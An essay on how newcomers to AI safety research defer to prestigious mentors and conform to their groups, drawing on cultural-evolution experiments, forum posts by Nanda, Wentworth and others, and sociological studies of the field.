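Jiménez and Mesoudi found mixed support for the view that people learn by copying those they admire. One question is whether people with prestige are actually more skilled. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues tested hunters among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and found that those with better reputations tended to have better aim, a stronger draw and more knowledge of animal calls, though not sharper eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, von Rueden and colleagues found that good hunters were still respected but had no more say than others in settling village disputes. Schooling and fluency in Spanish predicted who had more say. The researchers suspected that respect for hunters was left over from a time when hunting mattered more. Prestige can lag in this way wherever the useful skills change quickly, and in AI safety they have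 changed several times in a decade.

People sometimes copy the prestigious even when they could copy the successful instead. Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi had participants design virtual arrowheads over three "hunting seasons". Throughout the game, players could see how long people had spent looking at each of four other players' designs, and they tended to copy the designs that got more attention. In the third season they could also see the scores. Copying the high scorers would have worked better, but players kept using attention about as much as scores, even though attention had nothing to do with success in this game.

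Later experiments suggest that people use prestige more sensibly. In one, reported in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, groups in Finland uncovered squares in a grid to guess a hidden pattern, and could copy one another's guesses. They relied on prestige least when they could see who was doing well without giving anything up. When they had to give something up for that information, they used prestige as much as when they had nothing else to go on. The same researchers asked established volunteer groups in Cornwall to choose someone to answer a bonus quiz round for everybody. The groups chose the person with the highest score over the person they most respected.

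The 2026 study *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* is more worrying for a field like AI safety. In its experiment, prestige was a reliable sign of skill in every condition except the one where participants had the poorest information about how well others were doing. In that condition the link was much weaker, and several low-skill participants gained considerable prestige. In the study's model of how prestige-based copying could evolve, prestige was a strong sign of ability under a wide range of conditions. These results are consistent with the theory, but they suggest that copying by prestige goes wrong when hardly anybody can see results, which is also when learners have the least other information to guide them.

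Experience doesn't always reduce deference either. Verpooten and Dewitte showed portraits to art experts and laypeople, and told some of them that the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The museum's name had little influence on the laypeople, who mostly went by how attractive the faces were. The experts liked the pictures more when they came with the museum's name, apparently because they admired the artists. In the invented PhD, the student defers less over time because they keep finding out who was right, but nobody can find out in that way whether a portrait is good.

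### Whether prestige spreads to other subjects

Henrich and Gil-White expected prestigious people to have influence outside their own field, since a learner who copies everything will copy their opinions too. Film stars who sell health advice are some evidence for this, but the effect looks more limited in experiments. Chudek and colleagues showed children of three and four two adults, one of whom had an attentive audience. The children tended to adopt that adult's preferences, but only for the kind of thing they had seen the adult choose. The adult's preference for certain foods, for example, did not affect which objects the children chose.

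Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, gave adults a quiz on several topics in which players earned prestige when others copied them. Participants strongly preferred to copy players with prestige in the topic at hand. When that option was unavailable, they chose players with prestige across the whole quiz, and they preferred using prestige from a different topic to having no information. People seem to rely on prestige from outside a topic mainly when they lack better information.

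That is less reassuring about copying research agendas than about copying film stars. Players in a quiz know that geography and sport are different topics, but building probes and predicting how much they will reduce risk are both called interpretability. A newcomer like Mira can therefore follow the sensible rule of trusting people within their subject and still trust her mentor too much.

A newcomer may need the community to teach her which signs of a good researcher to trust. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that biases in whom people copy are either innate and general, or specific to a subject and learned from one's culture. If so, she has no innate sense of what a good alignment researcher looks like, and learns it from the same people whose standing she is trying to assess.

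### Ten researchers with ten views

The best reason to adopt someone else's framing wholesale comes from a toy example by Nanda, in which the world has ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer with no way to choose between them should give each view a 10% chance of being right. But she will get much more done if she picks one researcher at random, adopts that person's views completely and commits to their agenda. Nanda argues that this beats dividing her effort in proportion to her beliefs, even if only one of the ten is right.

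The reason is that a framework takes time to learn. It guides the dozens of small decisions a researcher makes each week, such as which odd results to chase, and Nanda thinks a mentor's main role is to lend the student a framework until she has her own. Suppose one of ten agendas is right, each has a framework that takes six months to learn well enough to do useful research, and a newcomer has five years. If she learns one framework, she has 54 months left for research and a 10% chance of having chosen the right agenda, which gives her 5.4 useful months on average. If she learns five, she has 30 months left to divide among them, and an average of 3 are useful. Learning all ten would take the full five years.

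This calculation leaves the chance that the agenda is right at 10%, because choosing an agenda makes her effort more productive if it is right but doesn't affect whether it is. If each of the ten researchers has a follower who is 90% sure of their teacher's view, and at most one view can be right, then at least nine of the followers are badly mistaken, though all ten could still be making good use of their time.

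The difference matters whenever she does something other than her own research. Mira's visitor, for example, might have been deciding which agenda to fund. "I'm working on this as if it were right, and I'd give it one chance in ten" would have helped with that decision, unlike "this is the only approach that addresses the hard part." Nanda tries hard to keep his inside view separate from his all-things-considered view. He also thinks that almost every AI safety researcher with ideas for an agenda should get funding, including those whose agendas he considers worthless, and that all these agendas need enough people to carry them out.

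The example also depends on newcomers choosing at random, so the argument supports committing to somebody but not everyone committing to the same person. If ten newcomers each follow a different one of the ten researchers, one newcomer is certain to be on the right agenda, assuming there is one. If all ten follow whoever is most admired, and admiration is no guide to who is right, there is a 90% chance that none of them is on the right agenda. Each newcomer's own chance is 10% either way, so none of them has a personal reason to notice the problem.

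One objection is that people can't work like this. Nanda finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, and motivation is one of his main reasons for forming his own views. A researcher who reminds herself every morning that she is probably wasting her time may not last five years, so perhaps researchers need some extra confidence to get anything done. This seems partly true, and people surely differ in how much they need. But Turner promoted Pope's theory while giving it a 5% probability, and start-up founders often work very hard on companies that they know will probably fail. Even if a researcher needs more confidence than the evidence supports in order to work, she doesn't need to pass it on to visitors.

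A fellow can also check whether her confidence comes from evidence. Before she starts, she should expect to end up, on average, about as confident as she is now. What she learns may raise or lower her 10%, but if she could foresee a rise, she should make it straight away. The same applies to a cohort. If nearly all of its fellows finish more confident in their mentor's agenda than they began, either they all happened to start out too doubtful or something besides evidence raised their confidence.

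### Whether apprentices stop deferring

The case for copying holds only if learners can see who is succeeding and eventually stop deferring.

A commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, thinks that people copy those who show visible signs of doing well, such as wealth, confidence that their work is useful and membership of a growing coalition. In the commenter's view, interpretability researchers have far more of these than the older school of alignment, which says that the problem is hard, that nobody knows what they are doing and that the answer will take careful philosophy and mathematics. The commenter plainly prefers the older school, but wealth and growth don't show that interpretability is wrong and are weak evidence that it is right. The evidence is weak because, while a hunter's full larder comes fairly directly from his hunting, a researcher's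 salary at an AI company mostly depends on how much the company wants the work.

Copying alone would not be enough, even if people knew exactly how successful everyone was. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* cites a tournament between learning strategies in which most of the winning strategies combined copying successful individuals with learning independently.

Nanda's own career is a good example of the second condition. He learned interpretability under Chris Olah at Anthropic, and made it a top priority to absorb as many of Olah's ways of thinking as he could. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he says he had hoped that researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. He had some reason to hope, because he had worked out the unexpectedly elegant method a small network used for a type of addition. He now thinks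 this ambitious version of interpretability hasn't worked out, and no longer expects the field to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He came to favour probes, which he describes as simple and boring, after his team compared them with a more elaborate technique. He says he went from seeing a low chance that the field is "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it is a medium one. If he remembers his earlier odds correctly, he spent years on the ambitious version while thinking it would probably fall short, much as his toy example recommends.

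Other apprentices have taken longer or gained less. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, a researcher recalls thinking in 2018 that one of the most important problems was getting AI systems to infer human values from human behaviour. They now consider most of their work on it basically useless. They had also shared what they call a standard academic view, that the systems learning what people want were too dumb to understand it, and had thought little about some of the deeper difficulties.

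*reflections on my first year of ai safety research* is by a trainee from an early MATS cohort who had applied to whichever mentors were available and wasn't very excited by the resulting work. The trainee didn't want to drive a project independently, and spent time improving their weak mathematics that would have been better spent on engineering, which they were good at. During the programme they became interested in mechanistic interpretability, which seemed to be the only agenda they could realistically get into that would be useful even if alignment turned out to be fairly hard. They took it up after going home. The choice shows some independence from the assigned agenda, and the trainee could give reasons for it, but interpretability was also attracting many other newcomers.

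These three cases show that people can outgrow an agenda they once took up, but not how many do. The share of MATS alumni who now work in the field, 75%, doesn't show this either, because it would be the same whether all of them had outgrown their mentors' opinions or none had. A programme could find out by asking fellows when they arrive, when they leave and two years later how likely they think their mentor's agenda is to reduce risk, and why. If copying is a stage of learning, their answers should move towards the mentor's during the programme, then spread out in both directions as they gain experience.

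## The view that the demand for independent opinions produces the pretence

A survey like that would work only if fellows felt free to give "my mentor thinks so" as a reason. Some people in the field suspect that many wouldn't. They think newcomers could copy openly with little harm, but the community expects everyone to think independently, so someone who has had three months to form an opinion on a very hard question passes off a borrowed one as her own.

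Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) described a conflict of this kind in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has brought many people into AI safety. In a footnote to *How and when should we incentivize people to leave EA bubbles*, he suggested that the community wants people who can think for themselves but gives status to those who appear to reach the same conclusions as its leaders. Anyone who wants to meet both expectations has to arrive at the leaders' conclusions and convince others that they did so independently.

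### Nanda's attempt to settle everything before graduating

In 2022 Nanda described how, when he was entering the field, he kept hearing that he needed to form an inside view about AI safety. He is an anxious person by his own account, and he took this to mean that he had to work out conclusively whether AI safety was a real problem and which research directions were useful. He thought he had to do this before graduating, in case he started on the wrong one. Working on something because smart people endorsed it seemed bad and low-status. But smart people also disagreed about the agendas, so he was trying to solve a problem that most of them must have got wrong. He began to find the whole subject unpleasant and almost gave up on the field. He had an easy alternative in quantitative finance, which he already knew he would enjoy.

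Nanda got past this by taking a year out for three internships, once he realised he could always go back to finance. A researcher at OpenAI also told him about starting without clear views and forming them gradually while working. Nanda then joined Anthropic without being sure it was his best option. A few months later he still had big gaps in his understanding, where he was confused or relying on other people, but he didn't think these gaps were doing his work much harm.

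He concluded that people can act without an inside view, and should say so when they do. A PhD trains someone to form an inside view of one narrow area, and it takes years. Whether advanced AI threatens humanity is a harder question than most thesis topics. An engineer can do excellent work by finding someone trustworthy and following their advice, and a researcher can commit to an agenda she doubts, as in Nanda's example of the ten researchers. He makes his own big decisions largely by deferring, and he tries to tell others which claims he has thought hard about and which he has taken on trust.

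Nanda's story shows that he felt deference was low-status, but it doesn't show that anybody looked down on him for it. A community organiser who read his account had felt the same, but put some of it down to personal anxiety. Some of the advice in circulation was also kinder than the version Nanda took in. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Shlegeris (2020) explained the thinking behind a workshop he had run for effective altruists. He wanted people to look for the whole argument connecting their work to a good outcome, but he warned against treating someone as "a chump" for believing what people they trust believe. He compared this to using the proof checker Lean, which lets a mathematician write "sorry" in place of a step she hasn't proved and carry on checking the rest. Similarly, a step in someone's argument for working on AI safety might rest on Nick Bostrom's word,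 which is fine as long as the person knows that it does.

In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) blames the pretence on a norm of debate found in a few communities, under which anyone who meets disagreement must either argue back or change their mind. Suppose Mira says over lunch that testing models from the outside misses the hard part of the problem, and a visitor disagrees. She holds the view because her mentor does, but that isn't an argument about testing. If she accepts the norm, she can either spend two weeks reading or bluff, and only bluffing lets her answer before lunch ends.

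Benson-Tilsen thinks original work deserves the most respect, deferring openly a decent amount, and deferring while pretending not to the least. In a debate, people who hide their deference tend to get more respect than people who admit it, at least until somebody notices the pretence.

People also don't say how much independence is enough. *why should i have opinions about ai timelines* (2026) points out that a completely independent forecast of when human-level AI will arrive would mean ignoring every existing forecast, learning machine learning from scratch and building one's own model of how computing power grows, which nobody recommends. The writer had half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose which forecaster to believe, and settled on "mindful deferring", which requires serious thought about the arguments themselves. Without such a standard, a newcomer can only judge her own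 independence by how independent everyone else sounds, and some of them may be pretending.

### Impostors who are right

In *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most people with impostor syndrome are right to feel less competent than their position suggests, though others usually reassure them. (A LARP is a live-action role-playing game, in which people dress up and act out characters.) He contrasts the median person in machine learning with Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for deep learning. Bengio can tell when a proposal asks the wrong question or will run into a known obstacle. The median person installs some software, loads a trained model, adjusts it and sees what happens.

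Bengio's ideas about how networks behave may be wrong, but they help him learn from failure. A researcher without such ideas remembers only which attempts failed, and so repeats the same mistake in a slightly different form.

On this account, people who feel like impostors are usually no worse than their colleagues, who typically don't understand the work either. The harm comes from having to hide their lack of understanding. Because they have a degree or a job title, others assume they understand the work deeply, so they pretend to, and only the few people who do understand can tell. Pretending leaves them little room to learn. Wentworth would rather they said they were at an early stage and treated learning as their main job. For instance, when an experiment fails mysteriously, they should find out exactly why before trying something else.

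The argument depends more on how many people lack understanding than on the feeling of being an impostor. In the comments, Wentworth guessed that 10 to 20% of researchers in machine learning have deep models of their field. Suppose 15 in 100 do. If feeling like an impostor had nothing to do with understanding, 85% of the people who felt it would lack such models and so be right. One commenter, Louis Jaburi, thought the feeling comes from comparing oneself with impressive people, and that ignorance alone doesn't cause it. The feeling might then be more common among able researchers, who tend to have impressive colleagues. If two-thirds of the 15 felt it and only one-third of the other 85, about 28 of the 38 who felt it would still be right. But if most researchers understand their field, the argument fails.

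Alex Turner asked what observations supported the claim about the median researcher. Wentworth answered that he based it mostly on a general sense from years of dealing with people in machine learning. He listed course syllabuses, papers, blog posts, CVs, and conversations at the Lightcone Offices and during MATS.

He also explained what he listens for. Training a network resembles walking downhill in a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. When training goes badly, one researcher suspects that it is moving slowly along the floor of a long, narrow valley. She can measure the shape of the ground, look for steps that zigzag, and try a method designed for such valleys, and she expects the results to agree. Another suspects that training is stuck in a shallow dip. With only that idea, he can do little except start again somewhere else and see if training improves. Either may be wrong,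 but she will learn more from finding out.

This is a good way to tell whether one person has a model, though Wentworth didn't say how many people passed. Thomas Kwa was sceptical. He said that many papers he had seen at ICML, a major machine learning conference, had deep models behind them, probably well over 5%, and that the average presenter had some reason to expect the method to work. He suspected that researchers have models but sensibly trust experiments more. He gave the example of two methods that stop a system from changing too much in one training step, of which the one with the weaker mathematical justification works better. Wentworth replied that "well over 5%" was compatible with a claim about the median, and that somebody without a model would probably have invented neither method, because they would not have worked out that oversized steps were the problem. Another commenter,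 Tao Lin, said the answer depends on who is counted, since most people advancing AI at companies like OpenAI understand deep learning about as well as Bengio.

Conversations at MATS and the Lightcone Offices are unrepresentative of machine learning as a whole but more representative of newcomers to AI safety, so Wentworth's impression may be more reliable for people like Mira than for the field he was describing.

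The least sympathetic commenter thought that many people who say they have impostor syndrome are signaling status by announcing that their biggest worry is being ordinary. Another replied that a new cashier at McDonald's probably feels like an impostor too.

### Progress by people who don't know why it works

Wentworth's grandfather sold real estate for most of his life and did reasonably well. When business slowed in his later years, Wentworth asked him why clients chose him over other agents. The question shocked him because he had never thought about it. He worked out that he used to meet clients through town politics, which he had largely left. He could tell from his income that his approach worked, so he hadn't needed to know why until business slowed.

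According to Wentworth, how much people like this contribute to a field depends on how hard it is to build a general model of what is going on, how many easy discoveries remain, and how good the feedback is. If models are scarce but easy discoveries and feedback are plentiful, many people trying things at random can produce most of the progress. This is much less likely if either the easy discoveries or the feedback is missing. Alignment questions vary in how well they meet these conditions.

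1. *Building models.* This is fairly easy for a circuit in a small network and much harder for a system far more capable than its overseers, where experienced researchers still disagree about which difficulties matter.
2. *Easy discoveries.* Today's systems seem to offer plenty, such as the simple probes that Nanda's team came to favour. Whether any of these will help with much more capable systems is disputed. A comment on *principles for alignment agency projects* quotes Wentworth's opinion that the commonest failure among self-described alignment researchers is looking for clever ways to avoid doing hard things. The commenter answers that anyone truly worried about badly specified goals should want to help people all over the world specify them better, and counts this as a hard thing too. People who disagree about which parts are hard will also disagree about who is dodging them.
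3. *Feedback.* An experiment can quickly show that a probe misses lies, but not that a whole agenda is beside the point. In a comment on Shlegeris's post, Ngo drew a similar contrast between start-ups and effective altruism. A start-up with a bad idea eventually fails, while a movement with a bad idea can go on pouring resources into the wrong thing.

Someone who pretends to understand alignment could therefore do well for a long time without the kind of bad news that Wentworth's grandfather got when the clients stopped coming. She could choose an agenda because her friends had chosen it, run careful experiments and publish good papers for ten years. Her colleagues would take the papers as evidence that she had understood the problem all along, and eventually she might too.

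### Disagreeing in order to look clever

A person can also try to seem independent by disagreeing. Scott Alexander (2010) explained in *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* how disagreement can become a way of showing off. In his example, any five-year-old knows that death is bad. It takes more subtlety to notice that death also has some benefits, such as giving new generations room to develop, so pointing them out is a way to look intelligent. Somebody who wants to look cleverer still can then distinguish himself from the people who do this by returning to the child's opinion with better arguments, which Alexander calls meta-contrarianism.

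He expects the pattern wherever one side of a question has obvious points in its favour, the other has subtle ones, and the truth is hard to establish. He doesn't expect it where the truth is plain, as in the sum of one and one. The signal also takes little effort to send, because once one person has thought of the subtle point, everyone else can copy it. A LessWrong user recalls asking a group whether anyone had ever tried pouring money into schools indiscriminately. The others were impressed by the question's apparent sophistication, although the user knew less about education than any of them.

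Opinions about alignment could form the same kind of ladder. A beginner thinks that developers can just train an AI to behave well. A reader of LessWrong replies that training may only teach it to behave well when watched. A third person says that ordinary training has worked better than the theorists expected. Each of them might have good reasons, but a newcomer could also climb the ladder in a month by noticing which opinion made the last speaker sound naive.

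How fashionable an opinion is among clever people doesn't show whether it is true. Alexander agrees with the meta-contrarians about death but disagrees with their scepticism about global warming. He advises readers to be especially suspicious of a wish to contradict the prevailing opinion among clever people when doing so is a lot of fun.

### Whether abler people diverge

Replying to Cotton-Barratt, a commenter called Emrik claimed that mostly less competent people are tempted to conform for status, while more competent people are tempted to diverge for it. Emrik suspected that many able alignment researchers were embarrassed when their cause became mainstream in effective altruism, and admitted to sometimes wanting, for the same reason, to apologise for prioritising AI. The comment offers no other evidence.

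The closest research is about countersignaling, which means showing confidence by declining to show off. In *Too Cool for School?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (1998) give the example of a job candidate deciding whether to mention her good grades. An employer values weak candidates at 100, middling ones at 600 and strong ones at 900. Weak candidates would have to lie to claim good grades, which would cost them 600 on average. The employer also hears from a former boss, who always praises strong candidates, never praises weak ones, and praises middling ones half the time.

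Suppose the employer believes that only middling candidates mention their grades. A middling candidate who keeps quiet will pass for strong half the time and weak the other half, which is worth 500 on average, so she does better by mentioning them and getting 600. A strong candidate can rely on her old boss. She gets 900 by keeping quiet, and mentioning her grades would only make her look middling. A weak candidate gets 100 by keeping quiet and nothing, on balance, by lying. The strong and weak candidates therefore both keep quiet. Feltovich and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment with two versions of such a game, which participants began by playing in almost the same way. Many participants in the strong role learned to stop signaling when the employer had extra information, but hardly any did when the employer had none.

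This gives Emrik little support. In the model the strong imitate the weak, whereas Emrik claims that people diverge more as they become more able. The experiment also assigned participants their quality and had nothing to do with opinions. The art experts who liked portraits better with a famous museum's name attached are a small piece of evidence against Emrik's claim, since prestige swayed them more than it swayed laypeople. Weak performers can also have reasons to diverge. The LessWrong post *narcissistic contrarianism* recalls Nate Silver's point, from his book on forecasting, that a novice pundit may have little to gain by staying with the crowd.

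Even if more capable researchers do disagree more often, this may be because disagreeing is less risky for them. Turner had an established reputation when he criticised the community in 2023, and most fellows don't. And if people take disagreement as a sign of ability, those who disagree will seem more capable whether or not they are.

The countersignaling model may be more useful for predicting who admits to deferring. A famous researcher can say "I haven't thought about it, I just go with Christiano" without anyone doubting her competence. A complete beginner can say much the same because he has no argument to offer. The people in between, including most fellows near the end of a programme, have the most to gain from producing their own argument. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI safety researchers, though Nanda did publish his advice about deferring after Anthropic hired him.

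### How pretence would differ from plain conformity

If newcomers only wanted to agree with the group, they would have no reason to hide where their opinions came from. They could say "Christiano thinks so", which would show loyalty to the right people. If they also want to look independent, saying this is embarrassing, so we would expect them to give his argument without his name.

They should also prefer long arguments to short ones. Nanda's first reason for worrying about AI was roughly that intelligence is important and smart people were worried. Later he could explain that training might produce a system with a goal its developers didn't intend, and that such a system would have reason to seek power. He notes that he still takes a good deal of the longer version on trust, including that human-level AI will come and that it will come from deep learning. The extra detail is progress, as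 he says, but a listener may assume that he has checked every step.

*Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, a set of workshop slides, gives participants five minutes to expand one of their beliefs into smaller claims. The slides state that the result will still contain "black boxes". A participant who forgets to mention these leaves the short exercise with an argument that sounds impressive.

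Third, we should expect small, conspicuous disagreements. Mira might argue with her mentor about which part of a network to probe, or say 70% where he says 80%, but never ask whether probes matter. Larger disagreements can lower a person's status. Another commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post, who was strongly committed to improving the long-term future, found that being sceptical about AI risk seemed to lower their status considerably among people with the same commitment. Most honest research also consists of small disagreements, so they prove little by themselves. It would be stronger evidence of pretence if Mira dropped her disagreement as soon as she had to choose where to put the probe.

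Some people who look as if they are pretending may have lost track of what they borrowed. Benson-Tilsen has mentored newcomers at MATS and several other programmes, and has watched many of them go round workshops openly asking established experts what to work on. He never managed to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to". Shlegeris admits that he often repeated arguments he turned out not to understand.

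A mentor could try to separate fellows who are bluffing from those who have forgotten where their opinions came from by telling them, before asking for their reasons, that "I'm trusting you on this" is an acceptable answer. Those who had been bluffing should start to give it. Those who had forgotten would keep arguing, but so would those who had worked out their opinions themselves, and the mentor would have to ask a few more questions to tell these last two groups apart.

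## The view that belonging matters more than rank

A fellow who has forgotten where she got an opinion may have picked it up from her friends rather than from anybody famous. On this view, newcomers adopt a framing mainly to stay part of a group they like, and the standing of leading researchers matters less than Turner's story suggests.

The desire to rise in a group and the desire to stay in it can have opposite effects on whether someone criticizes a popular research agenda. A clever objection may get her noticed, which helps if she wants to rise, but if she mainly wants to stay, she would rather not attract attention, even for a correct objection. The pressure to agree can come from equals, so it could be strong even in a reading group where nobody has met a famous researcher. It should ease once her friends convince her that they would keep her in the group whatever she thought, though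 that reassurance would do little for someone who wanted admiration.

### A data scientist in Finland

The most detailed account comes from far outside the hubs. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist with a master's degree in computer science, describes going years without forming an opinion. She joined her university's effective altruism club in 2018, partly to keep seeing her friends after graduating. The first two people to tell her about AI risk had both studied philosophy, and she spent an hour over lunch explaining to one of them how machine learning works. She grew fond of the group and became an organiser of EA Finland, while more and more people around her cared about a danger she couldn't take seriously.

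She found several ways to avoid the question.

1. She said she didn't know enough. She had given up on *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, so the people who worried about AI clearly knew something she didn't, namely whatever was in the book.
2. She decided she wasn't talented enough to work on it anyway. She took a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours to mean that the work required a PhD from a specific group at a top university. Another student in her club heard the same passage and concluded that a motivated person didn't need a PhD at all.
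3. She told herself that other risks were more pressing. Pandemics seemed much likelier, for example, but she wasn't a biologist. Then she noticed that she seemed to find a catastrophe plausible only when she knew nothing about the subject.

For a while she also thought that "AI" meant something different in effective altruism than it did at her job, so her skills wouldn't apply there. She changed her mind when she saw an advertisement for an AI safety bootcamp that taught roughly what she already did at work.

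Each excuse let Hyvärinen stay in the group without agreeing or disagreeing, but her friends were watching her for clues. One had become less worried about AI because Hyvärinen, who worked on it but had no opinion, didn't seem worried.

In 2021 she decided to read until she understood. *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously. She much preferred *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and then joined an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. After its group meetings she felt relieved, as if to say "phew, they didn't notice anything". This made her realise that she had stopped taking part as herself and was speaking in what she calls a "me but AI safety compatible" mode. She used the right slang, referred to things she had read, readily compared machines with animals, and talked about what "we" should work on. The mode was useful, since people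 might not have wanted to deal with her uncertainty all the time. But it kept her from her own intuitions, so what she learned in discussions changed only the opinions of the person she was pretending to be.

Hyvärinen would have looked a lot like Mira to someone across the table, but unlike Mira, she did not come to believe what she was saying. Experiments on people who speak to an audience from their own group offer evidence on whether speakers more often come to believe what they say or remain unconvinced.

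Hyvärinen also noticed that she was afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter. That would mean effective altruism had made an enormous mistake about one of its main priorities, and that something was wrong with how it made decisions. In each conversation, she would have to choose between hiding her opinion and risking the other person's cooperation, and she might have to leave the movement. Concluding that AI risk did matter was far more comfortable, because it came with a cause of supreme importance, funding, people she admired and a shortage of workers with her skills. She thought she would be better off if she could press a button that convinced her of it.

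She had nearly every social reason to believe but still didn't. The simplest form of this view, that wanting to stay is enough to make people agree, doesn't easily explain her case. Her wish to belong stopped her from finishing the thought.

She then asked her friends whether they would still be her friends if she decided that she didn't know whether AI safety was important, didn't want to spend more time finding out, and would assume it wasn't. They said they would, and that they would still want her in the group unless she started actively working against AI safety. They wouldn't be very surprised either, because they thought lots of people had fuzzy opinions. She concluded that the demand for a coherent view came mostly from her.

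If fear of losing her friends had been the main obstacle, this should have freed her to make up her mind, but she still hadn't by the end of the post. However, she wrote the post soon afterwards, and her friends could speak only for themselves, not for the movement she was afraid of having to leave. The one exception they made also suggests that they would tolerate doubt more easily than opposition.

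She had worried that strangers would be angry with her for disliking *Superintelligence*. The course's designer replied that neither that book nor *Human Compatible* was very persuasive, and guessed that her doubts came from unusually high standards. The designer also reworded a passage in the curriculum that she had criticised for loosely describing an AI system as deceiving people. This looks like a small case of pluralistic ignorance, although only about the books, since the designer did think AI risk was important.

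Hyvärinen had little contact with professionals. She knew the field through her local group, online reading, one virtual conference and the course, and by "AI safety enthusiasts" she mostly means people who were considering a career in AI safety. Her account therefore offers a good deal of evidence about how people first meet the field, but little about research offices. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes the opposite failure at the same early stage. Members of a reading group may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments, or notice that they are confused and believe the conclusions anyway.

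### How a group can agree without anyone giving way

The links Hyvärinen's friends sent her seldom cleared up her confusion, so she eventually asked what they had read before they became convinced. The most common answer was that they had always known AI was important, which was why they had started reading. On the course, she looked for people who had worked in machine learning before they became interested in AI safety. She found three, and all of them mentioned *Superintelligence*, the book that had put her off. Perhaps the group agreed because people who already shared its views had joined it, and nobody around her had changed an opinion to fit in.

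Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for AI risk and 100 of them find it convincing. Of those 100, 60 join a local group. Of the other 900, 18 join because they like the people. The group then has 78 members, and 77% of them are convinced. A newcomer sees a large majority, even though 90% of the people who heard the argument were not convinced and nobody changed their mind to fit in.

*My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023), applies similar reasoning to arguments. Sempere thinks the risk is important but distrusts people who treat it as almost certain. A small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time on arguments for the danger, and no community has spent as much on arguments against it, because people who think the idea is nonsense usually do something else. Newcomers also arrive one at a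 time, each with an objection or two, and the community has a reply to each objection. It can win every conversation even if the objections together would make a strong case.

One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to religious apologists, who sincerely feel they are winning because their opponents haven't read the standard replies. The forecaster also pointed out that defenders of evolution had websites full of standard replies to creationists. A side that wins most of its arguments may be right, but winning is weaker evidence than it feels to the winner, and an outsider who loses an argument at a party shouldn't change her mind as much as the winner expects.

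Sempere thinks selection is only part of the explanation. He observed that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area is often very "helpful" in getting people to raise their estimates of the risk, and selection alone can't explain why people change their minds after they arrive. He suspects that leading people there associate high estimates with being rational, which rewards newcomers for finding arguments for high estimates. He also thinks that taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more likely to accept unusual beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

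People who move to the Bay Area also meet researchers who know more than they do, so their estimates may rise because of what they learn rather than the company they keep. The estimates should stay high after people leave if learning explains the rise, but drift back if company does. Nobody seems to have checked whether estimates change after people leave.

### What outsiders have found

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four settings where the group forms and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student can move from a campus reading group to the forums and then to a job, and still spend her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

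The study began in 2022, when Ahmed and her colleagues were at Princeton. According to her interview in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, they started with the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They found that recruits came mostly from a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*. People with similar training and the same reading list would agree on a lot even if they never met.

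Ahmed's most telling observation about belonging comes from what she told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, rather than from the study. She said that people wearing effective altruism merchandise would tell her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. They clearly valued belonging, but they could admit to a stranger that they disagreed, apparently without feeling that they had to stop wearing the merchandise. It is easier to say this to an outsider than to the group, though, and Ahmed didn't report what the same people said at meetings.

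Ahmed is also a critic who told Overthink that many institutions had quickly fallen for hype, and she regards much of the worry about existential risk as speculative. A more sympathetic researcher might have described the same reading list as a curriculum. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on the study to warn of an "epistemic monoculture", in which everybody produces knowledge in the same way. Close networks and shared jargon make that risk plausible. But to show that the community changes its members' beliefs, researchers would have to ask people what they believe before and after they join. Ahmed has since interviewed people who work on alignment, and she planned to share preliminary findings at a talk in May 2025, according to the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence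 (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). Interviews may reveal more about individual beliefs than forums and prize rules can.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), measured how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased hiring software. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442. Then they drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking those who had written together.

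Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, safety or ethics. If authors who wrote only on safety and authors who wrote only on ethics had paired off at random, the figure would have been about half. Chains of co-authors up to five steps long connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

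Other results in the study are less dramatic on inspection. The connection between the two camps depends heavily on a few people, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58% of the shortest paths between them. The figure was still about 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration arises because a few people in AI write papers with a wide range of colleagues. Also, 51% of the authors in the network had matched terms from both lists, so many researchers know some of the other camp's vocabulary even if they rarely write with its members.

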